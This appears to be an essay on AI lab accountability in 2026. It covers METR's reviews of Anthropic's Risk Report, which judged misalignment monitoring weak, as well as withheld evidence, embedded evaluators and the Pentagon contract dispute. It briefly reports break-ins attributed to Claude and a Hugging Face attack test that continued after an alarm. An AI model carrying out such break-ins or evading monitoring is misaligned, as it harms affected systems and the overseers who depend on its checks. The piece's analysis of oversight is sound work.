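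On 20 October, in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk had been low in July, but thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

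The reason for the agreement matters more than the agreement itself, since if the July models were safe because their capabilities were weak, the reassurance will not last as models improve. Anthropic released a stronger model on 9 November.

This was a fairly light review. The three reviewers saw the internal version of the report and no other company data. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any passage, but did neither. METR says that the company's feedback led only to minor changes and did not affect the conclusions. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

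### More access, less published evidence

METR had much more material for its November work. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, the company provided figures on training and computing power, test results for internal models, its own forecasts, and interviews.

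METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range was roughly 1.3 to 3 times, as Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thought AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. But it found that the August report had understated the acceleration, and that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further. From her own reading of the evidence and the policy, she thought the company had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

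METR published its review on 5 November, publicly questioning Anthropic's August position that it had not met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. It is unclear whether the review prompted this change, but no letter grade is known to have been followed by a comparable one.

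But the public cannot check METR's work. Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of what might slow progress, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say which ones depended on the missing evidence. It warned that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal.

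METR saw little in October and published all of its review. In November it saw a great deal, but had to leave out much of what persuaded it. A company has a fair reason to hide training data from its competitors, but less reason to hide how it made a decision. Knowing when directors first saw a draft Risk Report, or that the Responsible Scaling Officer had asked for another week, would not help anyone build a better model.

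METR assessed the size of the risk, so its reviews do not show whether the officer can stand up to the chief executive. A reviewer with the same access could find out, probably within a few days, by reading meeting minutes and interviewing people.

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to bring in "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company. At Anthropic, they are supposed to have access comparable to an employee's. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the first is the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic will pay directly. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. Some evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

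That objection is strong. Accenture has plenty of staff and experience of large companies, but it could lose a partnership worth far more than the evaluation if its report is harsh. Illinois will bar auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and someone will have to decide whether a joint business group counts. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would fund the work themselves, which would avoid the problem if they can afford enough staff.

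### The Pentagon dispute

Grades and reviews are useful partly because people expect a well-designed company to behave better under pressure. Anthropic faced such a test in February 2026, when the US Department of Defense demanded unrestricted use of Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use the model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei refused to drop those limits, and the company lost the contract.

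The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems. A federal court in California found in August that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and that ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

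OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time. Altman said publicly that the deal ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. According to Zvi in *AI #166*, Google followed in the spring with a contract that allowed "all lawful use" and under which the government could have safety barriers changed or removed on request. He considered Google's conduct far worse than OpenAI's because nobody had given Google a deadline.

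In *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, a paper whose abstract appears on LexBlog, Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA attributes the difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's behavior to "leadership conviction, not corporate form". Goldblatt argues that OpenAI did not visibly resist, even though it had the most elaborate arrangements for protecting a mission of any frontier developer, while Anthropic's leader was willing to risk the business despite having thinner arrangements.

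He also argues that OpenAI's structure did so little because the friction it creates comes at the wrong moments. For example, the Safety and Security Committee's power over releases does little when a government wants different terms for a model already on sale. Its broader approval right might have covered a military agreement, but outsiders cannot tell without seeing the unpublished contract.

### How much the dispute can prove

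Goldblatt compares only two companies, and they were negotiating different things. If Altman described his contract accurately, the Pentagon agreed to give OpenAI some of what Anthropic lost a contract over. OpenAI might have accepted weaker wording, or the Pentagon might have been readier to compromise after making an example of Anthropic. The full text of the contract would help to show which, but OpenAI has not published it.

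Outsiders have not seen the boards' deliberations, so they can't tell whether Anthropic's directors told Amodei in advance that they would support a refusal or he informed them afterwards. If they promised support in advance, the governance structure contributed to the refusal. Even if they didn't, the structure may have made the refusal easier to survive, because the directors of a public benefit corporation can put its purpose ahead of a contract, and investors at that time elected only one of them. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of a leader's convictions from the effect of a structure that allows the leader to act on them.

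Including Google makes the comparison less clear. SaferAI's governance scores from before the dispute ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Google DeepMind third. That order matches how firmly the three resisted, if one accepts Zvi's view of Google. But three companies can be ranked in six ways, so a meaningless score would match one time in six. SaferAI's criteria also concern catastrophic risks and have little to do with military contracts. The AI Safety Index gives the same order, but its experts graded in June, when they already knew which companies had refused.

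It is also unclear whether refusing shows accountability at all. An unelected chief executive refused what an elected government wanted. People who dislike mass surveillance will be glad of the result, but it is odd to rely on a private veto over military policy. The veto was also limited. The AI Safety Index panel criticised Anthropic over a reported link between its technology and a strike on a school in Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system, and that the use did not break the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

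### Persons or institutions

Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, argued in November 2026 against relying on trusted individuals. Amodei's record gives her argument some support, because he gave up one expensive promise and kept another in a single week, under the same board. On 24 February, Anthropic published the version of its policy that dropped the commitment to pause. Three days later, the press reported that he had refused the Pentagon's demand.

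He may have had good reasons for both, but an outsider would have struggled to predict which promise would survive. In the autumn, Nathan Calvin of Encode criticised the company for the abandoned commitment, a draft bill that would have overridden much state law, and a letter to Congress that blamed break-ins by Claude on a misconfiguration, an explanation Anthropic later walked back. Amodei replied with his own list, described in Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, which included the Pentagon clash, support for SB 53 and the delay to Mythos. He conceded that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each. Both lists are accurate enough that knowing who can overrule him is more useful than asking whether he is trustworthy.

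David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, made a different argument when he resigned in October 2026. He thinks the companies are not being careful enough, but that new rules and laws will not fix this without a change of culture. Zvi agrees in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, arguing that people determined to get around a rule usually manage it. This fits the Hugging Face attack, where on-call staff let the test continue after an alarm. The founders' convictions could not have helped there because none of them was on call.

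A lab's culture is harder to grade than its policies, and the Future of Life Institute admits that its index may undervalue culture as a result. Culture is also fragile, since a habit of speaking up can take years to build and a few unexplained dismissals may do it lasting damage.

Institutions can fail too, and Fried and Reiter argue that mission guardians can wreck what they were meant to protect. Goldblatt does not want to abolish these guardians either. He thinks structure cannot prevent a failure of governance but can expose it and give it consequences, so that regulators have something to respond to. On that view, a safety committee would have been most useful in the Pentagon dispute if it had published its vote. OpenAI might have signed the same contract, but the public would know which directors had approved it and why.

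Amodei's convictions protect Anthropic's limits on surveillance only while he runs the company, and the board will choose his successor.
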